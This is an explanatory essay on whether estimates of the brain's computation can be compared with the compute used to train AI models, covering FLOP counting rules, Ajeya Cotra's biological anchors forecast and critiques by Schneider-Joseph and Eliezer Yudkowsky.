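# Whether Brain Computation Can Be Compared with the Compute Used to Train AI

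## Floating-point operations, synapses and training runs

Scientists have tried for decades to express the brain's work in the units that engineers use for computers. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) lists more than twenty attempts, starting with one by the mathematician John von Neumann in 1958. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil used their own estimates to forecast when computer hardware would match a brain.

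Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed. His estimate fed into a larger project by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who asked in 2020 how much computation it would take to train an AI whose effects would rival those of the industrial revolution. According to a summary of her draft report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI and computing, Cotra treated the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible. She then used the brain, and the evolution that produced it, to estimate how much computation training would take. Researchers still disagree over whether a brain's activity and a training run can be measured on the same scale.

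### Totals and rates

Computers store most of the numbers in an AI model in floating-point form, which, like scientific notation, represents a number as significant digits multiplied by a base raised to a power. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers. FLOP measures the total amount of work, while FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) measures the rate. Many papers write "FLOPs" or "FLOPS" for either one, so readers have to work out which is meant.

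The V100, an AI chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020, can perform roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the chip can perform at most 8.64 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in a day. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports its totals in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a whole day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Estimates of the brain's computation are rates, while the compute used in a training run is a total, so comparing them requires multiplying the brain's rate by a length of time. The result depends heavily on whether that time is an hour, a childhood or the whole history of animals. Training a model also takes far more compute than running it once. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image classifier, which uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

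Figures in this field are so large and so uncertain that people compare them by orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10¹⁹ is nine orders of magnitude above 10¹⁰. An estimate that is off by a factor of two is good by this standard. The range that Carlsmith finds plausible for matching a brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, spans four orders of magnitude, from a tenth of a V100 to a thousand V100s.

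### How to count a training run

Modern language models are neural networks. A network consists of layers of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers in them, the parameters, and training means adjusting the parameters until the network predicts its training data well. The data come as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most language models share a basic design, the transformer. A transformer is "dense" if every parameter takes part in processing every token, and for dense transformers engineers use a simple rule:

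training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six comes from the forward and backward passes. In the forward pass, the network takes in a token and makes a prediction. Each parameter multiplies one incoming number, and the computer adds the product to a running sum, which makes two FLOP per parameter. In the backward pass, the computer starts from the error in the prediction and works back through the layers to find out how to correct the parameters. At each layer, it calculates how the error would change if the layer's parameters changed, which guides the correction, and how the error would change if the layer's inputs changed, which it needs for the layer underneath. Each of these calculations takes about as many FLOP as the layer's forward pass, so the backward pass takes about twice as many. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models for Earth observation, counts two FLOP per parameter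 for a single layer's forward pass, two for the inputs in the backward pass and two for the parameters, for a total of six.

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), makes a convenient example. It had 174.6 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.746 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP

A single V100 at full speed would need about a hundred years to do this.

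The rule is a good approximation. It leaves out the operations that compare tokens with one another ("attention"), which typically came to less than a tenth of the total for the models in the GPT-3 paper. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a dense model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for this model, and the paper's more detailed count gives 6.74 × 10²⁴, about 7 percent more. The two-to-one ratio between the passes can also vary. Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI derived it on paper and checked it on small networks with a profiler, a tool that logs the operations a chip performs. The ratio was close to two to one for deep networks that process many examples at once. It fell towards one to one where the first layer accounted for most of the computation, since there is no layer beneath it, and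 rose to three to one where the computer updated the parameters after very few examples.

Some newer models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of the parameters, so their FLOP total depends on which parameters are counted. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, counts only the parameters used for each token. Trinity Large, one of the models it covers, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion act on any one token. With 17 trillion training tokens, its total is 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all 400 billion parameters would give a figure about thirty times larger. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and improves from rewards, also complicates the calculation. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass for producing the practice answers and another for scoring them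 with a reference model, and applies the factor of six only to the step that updates the parameters.

Outsiders often do not know a model's size or its training data. They can instead estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, the chips' peak FLOP/s and the fraction of that peak achieved in practice, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains. Epoch AI suggests 0.3 for that fraction in large language models. The European Commission (2025), which needs training totals to apply the EU's AI Act, accepts either method and allows an error of 30 percent, which is far smaller than the uncertainty in estimates of the brain's computation.

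### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell that specialises in receiving and sending signals. Branches called dendrites collect signals from other neurons, and a long fibre called the axon carries the neuron's own signal away. When incoming signals push the voltage across the cell's outer membrane past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, travels down the axon.

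The axon ends in branches that reach other neurons at synapses, junctions with a very thin gap between the two cells. A spike that arrives at a synapse can release chemicals called neurotransmitters, which cross the gap and raise or lower the voltage of the receiving cell. Release is partly random, and the fraction of spikes that trigger it ranges from less than one in ten at some release sites to more than nine in ten at others. The arrival of one spike at one synapse is called a synaptic event, and most estimates of the brain's computation start by counting these events.

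A synapse's weight is a single number representing the expected size of a spike's effect on the receiving neuron. Weights change with the past activity of the two neurons the synapse connects, among other things. These changes, called synaptic plasticity, are part of how brains learn and form memories. The parameters of an artificial network play a similar role, which is much of the reason people compare the two. But every parameter in a dense transformer is used in arithmetic for every token, whereas a synapse may go for seconds without a spike. Brains also signal in other ways, such as through chemicals that spread to whole groups of cells and through direct electrical contacts between neurons.

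The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced that figure to a study of four male brains and calculated that a sample this small can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five female brains gave a range of 61 to 73 billion. The discrepancy is a problem for neuroscience but makes little difference to a comparison with training compute, because the highest of these figures is less than twice the lowest.

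Synapses are harder to count, and here the uncertainty matters. Carlsmith gives 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron, and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ in the whole brain. The review *Multiscale Mechanobiology in Brain Physiology and Diseases* gives 1.5 × 10¹⁴, near the low end, based on about 7,000 synapses per neuron in the cerebral cortex. The cortex is the brain's folded outer layer and holds only about 16 billion of its neurons, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*.

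Firing rates are uncertain by a similar margin. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings from living brains usually show rates between 0.01 and 10. Even these may overstate the average, because electrodes tend to pick up the more active cells. Energy use also limits firing rates. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Carlsmith adopts an average of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, based mostly on such energy estimates. Multiplied by the number of synapses, this gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second.

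### Three questions about a common scale

Two quantities are commensurable if we can measure both on the same scale. People who ask whether brain computation and training compute are commensurable may be asking any of three questions, which are easy to confuse.

They may be asking how many FLOP a computer would need to reproduce what one synaptic event contributes to the brain's performance. The simplest answer is one, for adding the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. Researchers who think that the finer timing and chemistry of the synapse matter would give a higher number. Giving a number does not imply that synapses do floating-point arithmetic. Carlsmith compares the task to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge nearby is made of steel. A builder can work out a number of bricks that would be enough to do the same job, though a more efficient design might need far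 fewer. There is no definite answer to how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to until the builder explains what he means by the word.

People may also be asking whether a lifetime, or the whole of evolution, can be compared to a training run. Cotra counted a lifetime as the period from birth to age 32, which is about a billion seconds, so the total is the brain's FLOP/s times 10⁹. But living for a billion seconds may not resemble training, because a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, while engineers usually start a new network from random parameters.

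Evolution's operations are hard to count because a species changes through the births and deaths of its members, and a forecaster has to decide what counts as an operation in that process. The European Commission's guidelines allow AI developers to leave out exploratory experiments that only taught the researchers something, so a model's official compute total omits much of the search for the method that produced it. These rules don't settle whether to count evolution. If evolution corresponds to that search, it should be left out of the comparison, but if it corresponds to training, its total is far larger than any other in the comparison.

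Even if an estimate converts synaptic activity into floating-point operations correctly and covers the right history, a forecaster would not know from it how much compute an AI requires. That also depends on how efficiently machines learn compared with the brain or natural selection, which neither the lifetime estimate nor the evolutionary one measures.

The number of synaptic events in a brain performing a task can differ greatly from the number of FLOPs a computer needs for the same task. Suppose a person spends a minute multiplying two three-digit numbers in her head. At the rates above, her brain goes through something like 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ synaptic events in that minute, while a computer needs one FLOP to do the multiplication. Even if everyone agreed to count each synaptic event as one FLOP, the total would be useless for estimating how much computation the task requires on a computer.

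Researchers can also estimate the brain's computation without assigning a number of floating-point operations to each synaptic event. Moravec estimated that doing the job of the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, would take 10⁹ calculations per second, and scaled that up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. A neuroscientist could accept his figure while thinking that every proposed number of operations per synaptic event is arbitrary. She could also accept one of those numbers, and the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s based on it, and still deny that a childhood is a training run.

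Most participants in the debate hold one of three views. Cotra and the forecasters who follow her hold that an estimate of the brain's computation in FLOP, over a suitable period, can serve as an estimate of the compute needed to train an AI. Critics, including the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, hold that brains and machines use computation so differently that a figure for one does not indicate how much the other needs. A third group holds that brain figures can at most identify an amount of compute that would be sufficient, even if far less might be enough.

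## The view that brain figures can be turned into a training requirement

An estimate of the brain's FLOP/s suggests how powerful a computer must be to run an AI of similar ability, but not how much computing it takes to train one. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) tried to use such an estimate to work out the total FLOP needed to train a transformative AI (TAI) model with the algorithms and network designs of 2020. She then asked when a company could afford that much computing, given that algorithms improve, chips get cheaper and budgets grow. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), she estimated a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052. By 2026, Alexander thought a date in the 2050s was no longer plausible, as he wrote in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*.

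### Six anchors

Cotra developed six ways to use biology to estimate the least compute needed to train transformative AI. She gave each a probability of being roughly right and reserved 10 percent for the possibility that all six were too low.

| Anchor | What it takes from biology | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
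| Neural network, short horizon | The brain's FLOP/s | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | The brain's FLOP/s, the size of the genome, generation times | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The brain's FLOP/s | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The brain's FLOP/s, generation times | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation of all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
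| None of these | | More than evolution | 10% |

The medians span thirteen orders of magnitude, so the weights matter a great deal. Cotra set them by starting with the largest budget. She thought it 90 percent likely that the evolution anchor's budget or a smaller one would be enough, and 80 percent likely that the long-horizon budget or a smaller one would be. The 10-point difference is the evolution anchor's weight. She described the long-horizon anchor as a "naive default" that errs toward too much compute, and divided the 80 percent according to how plausible she found each way of needing less. She admitted that this was largely intuition, and could see how someone might put the 80 percent closer to a third.

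Only the lifetime and evolution anchors in Cotra's forecast treat a stretch of biological history as if it were a training run, and together they receive 15 percent of the weight. The three neural network anchors receive 65 percent. They take the brain's speed from biology and the rest mostly from experience with artificial networks. Epoch AI suggests they would be more accurately described as estimates of what it would take to train a model as good as the brain, since they do not correspond to any biological process. Showing that a childhood is nothing like a training run would therefore leave most of the forecast unaffected. The forecast is more vulnerable to the objection that the brain's activity has no meaningful value in FLOP/s, because every anchor except evolution is based on such a value, and the evolution anchor relies on a similar figure for much simpler nervous systems.

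### A lifetime of computation

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to calculate. Cotra took 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, which is the middle of Carlsmith's range on a logarithmic scale, and about a billion seconds for a person to grow from infancy to peak productivity:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

This is only about three times the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Cotra did not believe that would be enough, so she multiplied the estimate by 1,000, a figure she called somewhat arbitrary.

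Cotra's best evidence for moving it was that the AI systems of the day needed far more experience than a person gets. A person would take about 3,000 years to read GPT-3's training text, or roughly 100 of Cotra's 32-year lifetimes. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, practised for about 10,000 lifetimes. She also allowed for what babies may owe to evolution, such as a readiness to recognise faces or to expect objects to have edges, which a network might have to learn from scratch. Inefficient design would also raise training compute in two ways, because a network that needs more computation per second than a brain will usually have more parameters too, and so need more training data.

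These adjustments put the median at 10²⁷ FLOP, and an economic argument then raised it to 10²⁸. AlphaStar's training run used about 10²³ FLOP and cost around a million dollars. Cotra reasoned that if a run of that size could produce a transformative model, some company would already have done it. She ruled out everything below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of values between 10²³ and 10²⁷, with smaller reductions for higher values. This removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's probability and about 10 percent of the short-horizon anchor's, and barely changed the others.

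The lifetime anchor's median is 10,000 times the computation of an actual lifetime, and the last factor of ten comes from what companies had failed to do by 2020. Even after these changes, Cotra gave the anchor a weight of only 5 percent. She saw two ways it could be right, but thought both unlikely. A model might need thousands of times less computation than a brain and learn from very quick feedback, or researchers might find a way for a brain-sized network to learn from vastly less data than the trends of the time implied.

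### From the brain's speed to a training run

The neural network anchors start from the brain's computing speed and estimate the compute for a training run step by step. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need ten times the brain's computation, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person handles in one second, which for a language model is three or four words. This unit adjusts for how fast a model processes data. A model that uses a thousand times the brain's FLOP/s but reads a thousand times as fast matches the brain per subjective second.

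Cotra next estimated the number of parameters. Typical networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass. She based her estimate of how many passes a model would make per second partly on the pace of human activity. People speak about 2.5 words a second, read about 4, and react to events in about a quarter of a second. She also noted that a typical synapse receives a spike between 0.1 and 2 times a second. She settled on 0.1 to 10 passes per second, which gives a range of 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She thought designers would prefer the high end because a network with fewer parameters needs less data. She divided 10¹⁶ FLOP per second by about 30 FLOP per parameter per second and got 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, which is within the usual range for the number of synapses in a human brain and about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3.

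Larger networks need more training data, and Cotra used a formula for how much, drawing heavily on the experiments of Kaplan and colleagues. A network with P parameters needs 1,700 × P^0.8 data points, so ten times the parameters call for about six times the data. Each data point costs the model's FLOP per subjective second, F, multiplied by the number of subjective seconds it lasts, H. Multiplying everything together gives

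training compute = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8

With 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, P^0.8 is about 3.8 × 10¹¹, and the model needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points. If each data point lasts one subjective second, the total is 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, or roughly 10³¹. If each lasts a year, which is about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, the total is 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP.

These results are close to two of the medians in the table, but the match is partly accidental. Cotra's short-horizon category runs from 1 to 1,000 seconds. At its midpoint of 32 seconds, the formula gives 2 × 10³² FLOP, twenty times the median in her text. Epoch AI gives the short-horizon figure as 10³² FLOP. At the medium category's midpoint of 8.8 hours, the formula gives 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP, while Cotra's figure is 3 × 10³⁴. Cotra used a probability distribution for each input where this calculation uses a single value, which may explain some of the difference. These differences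 don't change the forecast much, because each category covers a thousandfold range of horizons.

The formula has to be extrapolated far beyond the networks it came from, since no one in 2020 had trained a network with anywhere near 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Even at the size of GPT-3, where it can be compared with a real system, it calls for 1.7 trillion data points, about six times the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used. One reader of *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a later essay on this part of the model, took its argument to be that the true exponent could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.6. If every version of the formula has to agree at the size of GPT-3, an exponent of 0.3 would cut Cotra's data requirement about fortyfold, and 1.6 would raise it almost four hundredfold.

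The calculation also magnifies errors in the brain estimate. If the brain performs 10¹³ FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, F and the parameter count both fall by a factor of 100. The smaller parameter count lowers the data requirement by a factor of 40, so the training requirement falls by a factor of 4,000. At the top of his range, it rises by the same factor. A range of four orders of magnitude in the brain estimate therefore becomes a range of about seven in the training requirement. For the lifetime anchor, the range stays at four because that calculation uses the brain's speed only once.

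### The effective horizon

Cotra called the effective horizon length, H, her biggest source of uncertainty. It is the length of a data point, meaning how much experience a learner needs, on average, before anyone can tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. A language model's horizon can be as short as a single token, because it predicts the next token and the right answer is available at once. If a model ran a business, the results of a change might take months to appear, and the model would have to run all that time to yield one data point.

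Noise is much of the reason that learning from distant results takes more compute. In gradient descent, the usual training method, the computer estimates which way to move each parameter to reduce the error. According to *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, these estimates vary more from sample to sample as the horizon grows, so training needs proportionally more samples to average out the variation.

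Cotra's argument for long horizons starts from how slowly gradient descent learns. OpenAI Five, a program that plays the team game DOTA 2, practised for the equivalent of 7,000 years, while professional players of such games train for a few years. She thought a single transformative model would have to learn new jobs or research fields about as quickly as a person does, because no one could put everything it would need to know into its training data. She doubted that researchers could write a learning rule that efficient, and thought they would more likely use gradient descent to find a network with its own, better way of learning, an approach called meta-learning.

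Human beings probably acquired their ability to learn through natural selection. A slight difference in how well two animals learn affects evolution only through the number of offspring they leave, which takes about a generation to become clear. Over the relevant part of evolutionary history, a generation lasted months or years. Cotra took this as a reason to expect that gradient descent might also need months or years of subjective time to distinguish a good learner from a slightly worse one. She assumed only that each trial might last as long as a generation, not that training would repeat all the computation of evolution.

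This is a fairly weak reason, as she recognised. The length of a generation depends on how long an animal takes to grow up and breed, and a researcher does not have to wait for either. She can give two models the same new task and compare their progress after an hour. Cotra used almost exactly this test as an example. She considered a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person, with a horizon of one hour, 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10⁹ parameters, which would place it somewhere between a bee and a mouse. By her formula, training it would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost about $200 million in 2020. (The calculation printed in her report puts 10¹¹ where the parameter count should go, which would give a cost of about $4 billion. Her answer is the correct one for 3 × 10⁹ parameters.)

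Cotra thought nobody had yet built such a model because training one was too expensive. This explanation makes the lack of strong meta-learning in 2020 compatible with her view. But a sceptic who thought gradient descent would never find a good learner, however much was spent on training, would also have expected no such model, so its absence could not show which of them was right.

Cotra gave several reasons why horizons might be much shorter. People can reward a model for steps they expect to help later, much as adults praise children for doing homework. Researchers can break a long decision into short reasoning steps and train a model on those. Skills learned on short problems may also carry over to long ones. OpenAI Five had a horizon of about two minutes, but it beat human players in games lasting around twenty minutes because its quick fighting made up for mediocre strategy.

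Most real tasks mix skills with different horizons, and a small share of slow ones can dominate the average. Cotra illustrated this with ten timescales, each ten times the one before, from one second to a billion seconds. Some fraction of the training data goes to the shortest timescale, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next, and so on. If the fraction is 80 percent, fewer than one data point in a million has the longest horizon, and the average horizon is about 15 minutes. If it is 20 percent, about 13 percent of data points have the longest horizon, and the average is 4.4 years. The training requirement differs between the two cases by a factor of about 150,000, and in 2020 nobody had the measurements needed to tell which was closer to the truth.

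She began her research expecting the slow skills to dominate and finished it very unsure. She gave the most weight to the medium category, from 17 minutes to about 12 days, because she expected the methods above to shorten a natural horizon of months by two or three orders of magnitude. Biology provides the starting point of months or years, and the reduction to a working figure of hours or days depends on what training methods can do.

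### The genome as a list of parameters

Evolution selected genomes rather than individual synapse strengths, and a genome is far smaller than the brain it helps to build. Cotra's genome anchor therefore bases the number of parameters on the size of the genome. Each DNA base pair takes one of four values, which is two bits, so the roughly three billion pairs in the human genome hold about 750 megabytes. The anchor keeps the brain-based 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second but assumes only one parameter per byte, or 7.5 × 10⁸, which is 400,000 times fewer than the neural network anchors assume. The horizon is long, between 1 and 32 years, because training is meant to find what evolution found by selection.

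The reported median is 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Using a five-year horizon and her other central values in the formula gives about ten times that. Both figures are well below the long-horizon neural network anchor's 10³⁸ FLOP, and almost all of the reduction comes from needing fewer data points.

Read literally, the genome anchor requires a network that performs more than ten million FLOP per parameter every second. Cotra did not expect researchers to invent one soon. They would have to either understand how genes direct brain growth or find an equally compact scheme without that understanding, and gradient descent might still be unable to search it. She took more seriously a looser reading, in which an ordinary large network learns mostly from short-horizon data and the genome is used to estimate how many additional long-horizon data points it needs.

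Cotra tested both readings against the video game example. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's. If the genome's size set the number of data points, a model able to learn new games would need about 7.5 × 10⁸ hour-long trials, costing under $3 million in total. By 2020, researchers had tried various approaches to meta-learning and could easily have spent that much, but no such model existed. Cotra counted this as substantial evidence against the genome anchor. It is better evidence than the absence of a $200 million model, because someone could have afforded to train the model that the genome anchor predicted.

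### Kidneys, leaves and machine learning

All six anchors also depend on a judgement about how well human designs compare with nature's. In the neural network and genome anchors, this judgement accounts for the factor of ten between the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and the model's 10¹⁶. Cotra also used it to widen the range around the evolution anchor, and a similar judgement helped to justify the thousandfold increase in the lifetime anchor.

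Some of the evidence came from Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised her on the report and had compared a number of inventions with their biological counterparts. A dialysis machine draws two to three kilowatts for about ten hours a week, or roughly 150 watts on average. If the kidneys use half a watt, a guess based on their share of the body's weight, the machine needs about 300 times as much power as they do, a difference of 2.5 orders of magnitude.

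How solar panels compare with plants depends on the measure. Panels capture a slightly larger share of the energy in sunlight than leaves do. But a fast-growing water plant can double its mass in half a day, while a solar panel takes thousands of days to produce energy worth what it cost, which makes the panel about four orders of magnitude worse on this measure. Christiano also compared the V100 chip with the brain and found it one or two orders of magnitude worse in FLOP per watt. That result relies on an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s, so any doubts about the estimate also apply to the comparison.

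Cotra concluded from this investigation that human products tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts and to take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to make. She thought the brain's FLOP/s was more like the energy an organ uses, and a lifetime's computation more like the energy needed to make the organ. This is partly why she moved the lifetime anchor further.

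Cotra also compared AI systems with animals whose brains perform about as much computation. According to Alexander, AlphaStar used about as much computation when playing as a honeybee's brain does, and Cotra found the two about equally impressive, though he questioned what they were supposed to be impressive at. After combining the two kinds of evidence, she settled on a penalty of one order of magnitude.

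David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of Alexander's blog, objected to this step in a comment that Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422* (2026). He put Cotra's estimate at about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one. That fits the engineering comparisons better than the single order of magnitude she finally used, but his criticism does not depend on the number. He pointed out that kidneys and leaves have little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020, so someone who made the same comparisons twenty years earlier or later would have found much the same gap.

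The result of Cotra's method depends on the year in which the forecast starts. She estimated the training requirement for 2020 and then lowered it each year as algorithms improved, by half every two to three years according to Epoch AI. Suppose a forecaster had used her method in 2000, with the same gap between nature and technology. At that rate of progress, the requirement would have fallen by a factor of about 250 by 2020. If the forecaster then repeated the comparisons in 2020, they would give the original requirement again. The two answers cannot both be right for 2020, and facts about natural organs such as kidneys don't show which to choose. Schneider-Joseph added that faster progress makes the problem worse. If algorithms halve the requirement every year, the two answers differ by a factor of about a million.

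Alexander called the point interesting and asked whether everyone who had worked on the report had missed it. Schneider-Joseph said that people had identified the problem by 2022 at the latest. Someone replied to his original comment, posted under *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, that Cotra had also compared AI systems with animals, and that this might escape the objection. It does to some extent, because the programs of 2000 were much weaker than AlphaStar, so the same exercise would have given a different result then. But the part of the adjustment that reflects 2020 rests on an impression, because AlphaStar plays one game, whereas a bee flies, forages and finds its way home, and there is no agreed way to decide which is the greater achievement.

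The engineering comparisons could still be a fair guide to how human designs usually compare with nature's once a technology is in wide use. That would be useful for judging a future AI, but Cotra needed to know how advanced the methods of 2020 were. The objection applies less to the lifetime anchor, because Cotra based its upward shift partly on how much experience GPT-3 and AlphaStar had needed, which is evidence about the machine learning of the time.

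An error of one order of magnitude in the adjustment would change the neural network anchors by a factor of about 60, since it affects the number of parameters and the amount of data as well as the computation per second. Epoch AI reports that Cotra expected the price of computing to halve about every two and a half years and, from 2025, spending on the largest training runs to double every two years. Combined with improving algorithms, these trends would produce a 60-fold change in four to five years, so the error would shift the projected date by about that long. That shift is noticeable for anyone who wants a date, but small compared with the uncertainty about horizons. It matters even less to Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy when Alexander wrote his 2022 essay. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticisms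 he had heard of the method and valued it for the limits it places on the date.

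## The view that brains and machines spend computation too differently to compare

Schneider-Joseph objected to one step in Cotra's method, but Yudkowsky (2021) rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He wrote the essay as invented conversations between a character called Eliezer and forecasters from different decades: Moravec in 1988, an unnamed person on the internet around 2006, and Open Philanthropy in 2020. Each forecaster takes a quantity from biology and estimates when computers will match it. Eliezer tells all three that the quantity has no useful connection to the amount of computing needed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human ability.

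### The 20-watt argument

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI should also run on 20 watts, or that it will arrive once computers can draw that much power. Computers have drawn far more than 20 watts since the 1940s, so that forecast would have failed long ago.

Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second and used the figure to forecast when machines would match people. Yudkowsky objects that if we could generally infer an AGI's consumption from a brain's, we could base the forecast on watts just as well as on operations. Because the argument from watts gives an absurd answer, he concludes that the general rule "Proves Too Much" and must be wrong.

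The natural reply is that brains and computers use energy in quite different ways. People digest food and turn it into ATP, the molecule that carries energy inside cells, and neurons use the ATP to pump ions back across their membranes. A chip's transistors switch an electric current on and off. Yudkowsky agreed, and answered that brains and AGIs would use computation in quite different ways too. The mismatch in energy is obvious only because people know how each system uses energy. Nobody knew in similar detail how a brain turns computation into thought, or how the first AGI would. Yudkowsky thought that "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock", meaning that two such unknowns give no reason to expect a match.

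He also argues that if a forecaster expects almost any detail she learns about the two systems to make their use of computation look less alike, she should trust the comparison less now, before she learns the details. The rule is sound, but its premise is a prediction about what researchers will find, and some findings have made brains and machines look more alike. Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022), an essay on the physical limits of computation, points out that artificial networks trained on natural images usually develop early features like those in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. This similarity is in what they compute, however, and two systems can arrive at the same features after very different numbers of operations.

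### Changing the quantity

Yudkowsky also argued that forecasters cannot fix the method by counting something else. Moravec counted the operations a brain performs while running. The person on the internet objected that creating a mind takes more computation than running one and counted the operations of all the brains in evolutionary history, about 10⁴³. Open Philanthropy replaced evolution with gradient descent and estimated the parameters and training examples that a brain-sized network would need.

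Each forecaster thought the previous one had counted the wrong thing. According to Yudkowsky, they all mistakenly assumed that a measurement of biology indicates what engineers will need. Combining several such measurements and giving each a wide range, as Cotra did, would not help if none of them is relevant to the answer.

Yudkowsky's history of failed forecasts is weaker evidence than it appears. In Yudkowsky's essay, Moravec predicts human-level AI for about 2010. Christiano replied in the comments that Moravec had expected a $10 million supercomputer to be powerful enough for a humanlike machine before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to match it by 2030. Moravec seemed to expect the large effects between those dates. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, found a prediction in Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* that personal computers would match the brain's computing power within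 40 years, and that machines would surpass people in every important way within 50. Those deadlines are 2028 and 2038, so neither had passed when Yudkowsky counted the forecast as a failure.

The computation a forecaster should count depends on how people build AI. In 1988, programmers wrote a chess program and ran it, perhaps after some trial games to adjust the value of a knight or a bishop. Neural networks with more than about three layers could not learn properly then. AI development did not yet include a separate training phase that used millions or billions of times as much computation as a single run, so Moravec could not have known to include one.

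### How required compute depends on knowledge

The 20-watt argument rests on the claim that the compute needed for AGI has no single value. Yudkowsky divides a forecast into three parts: the computing power available each year, the knowledge available each year about how to build a mind, and the computing power AGI would require at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first with some confidence, but nobody has a graph of the second or third.

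The computation needed for AGI falls as engineers' knowledge grows, and AGI becomes possible when someone can afford the amount needed. Measuring the brain gives the computation used by one mind that natural selection built. It does not show how much engineers would need to know to do as well, or how much computation they would need with their current knowledge.

Yudkowsky illustrates the difficulty with a joke, "Moore's Law of Mad Science", which says that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops one point every 18 months. Even if the law were true, nobody could use it to predict the date of the disaster without knowing the minimum IQ today. Similarly, a forecaster who knows how fast the compute requirement is falling still needs to know its present level, and Cotra based her estimate of that level partly on biology.

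Eliezer's imaginary Moravec answers, reasonably, that evolution has no foresight, so if 10¹³ operations per second were enough for it to produce a human mind, engineers with as much computing should not find the task very hard. Eliezer replies that, by this reasoning, the supercomputers of 1988 should have matched the vision and agility of a spider. They did not, so Moravec's argument failed a fair test. In 2020, Cotra compared AlphaStar with a honeybee and found them roughly even. Her comparison is impressionistic, but we would expect such a change if what a given amount of computation can achieve depends on knowledge.

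Yudkowsky suggested that readers who insisted on using biology imagine a scale with evolution at one end and a single brain at the other. A researcher in 1960 with unlimited computing might have had no quicker route to AGI than simulating evolution, which would take 10⁴³ operations. Gradient descent lowered the requirement by about ten orders of magnitude, and further discoveries would bring it closer to the amount of computation one brain uses. He considered both ends bad anchors and offered the scale only as a less mistaken way to use them. Kokotajlo objected that Cotra's model already did this, because it gave weight to anchors along the whole scale and lowered the requirement every year.

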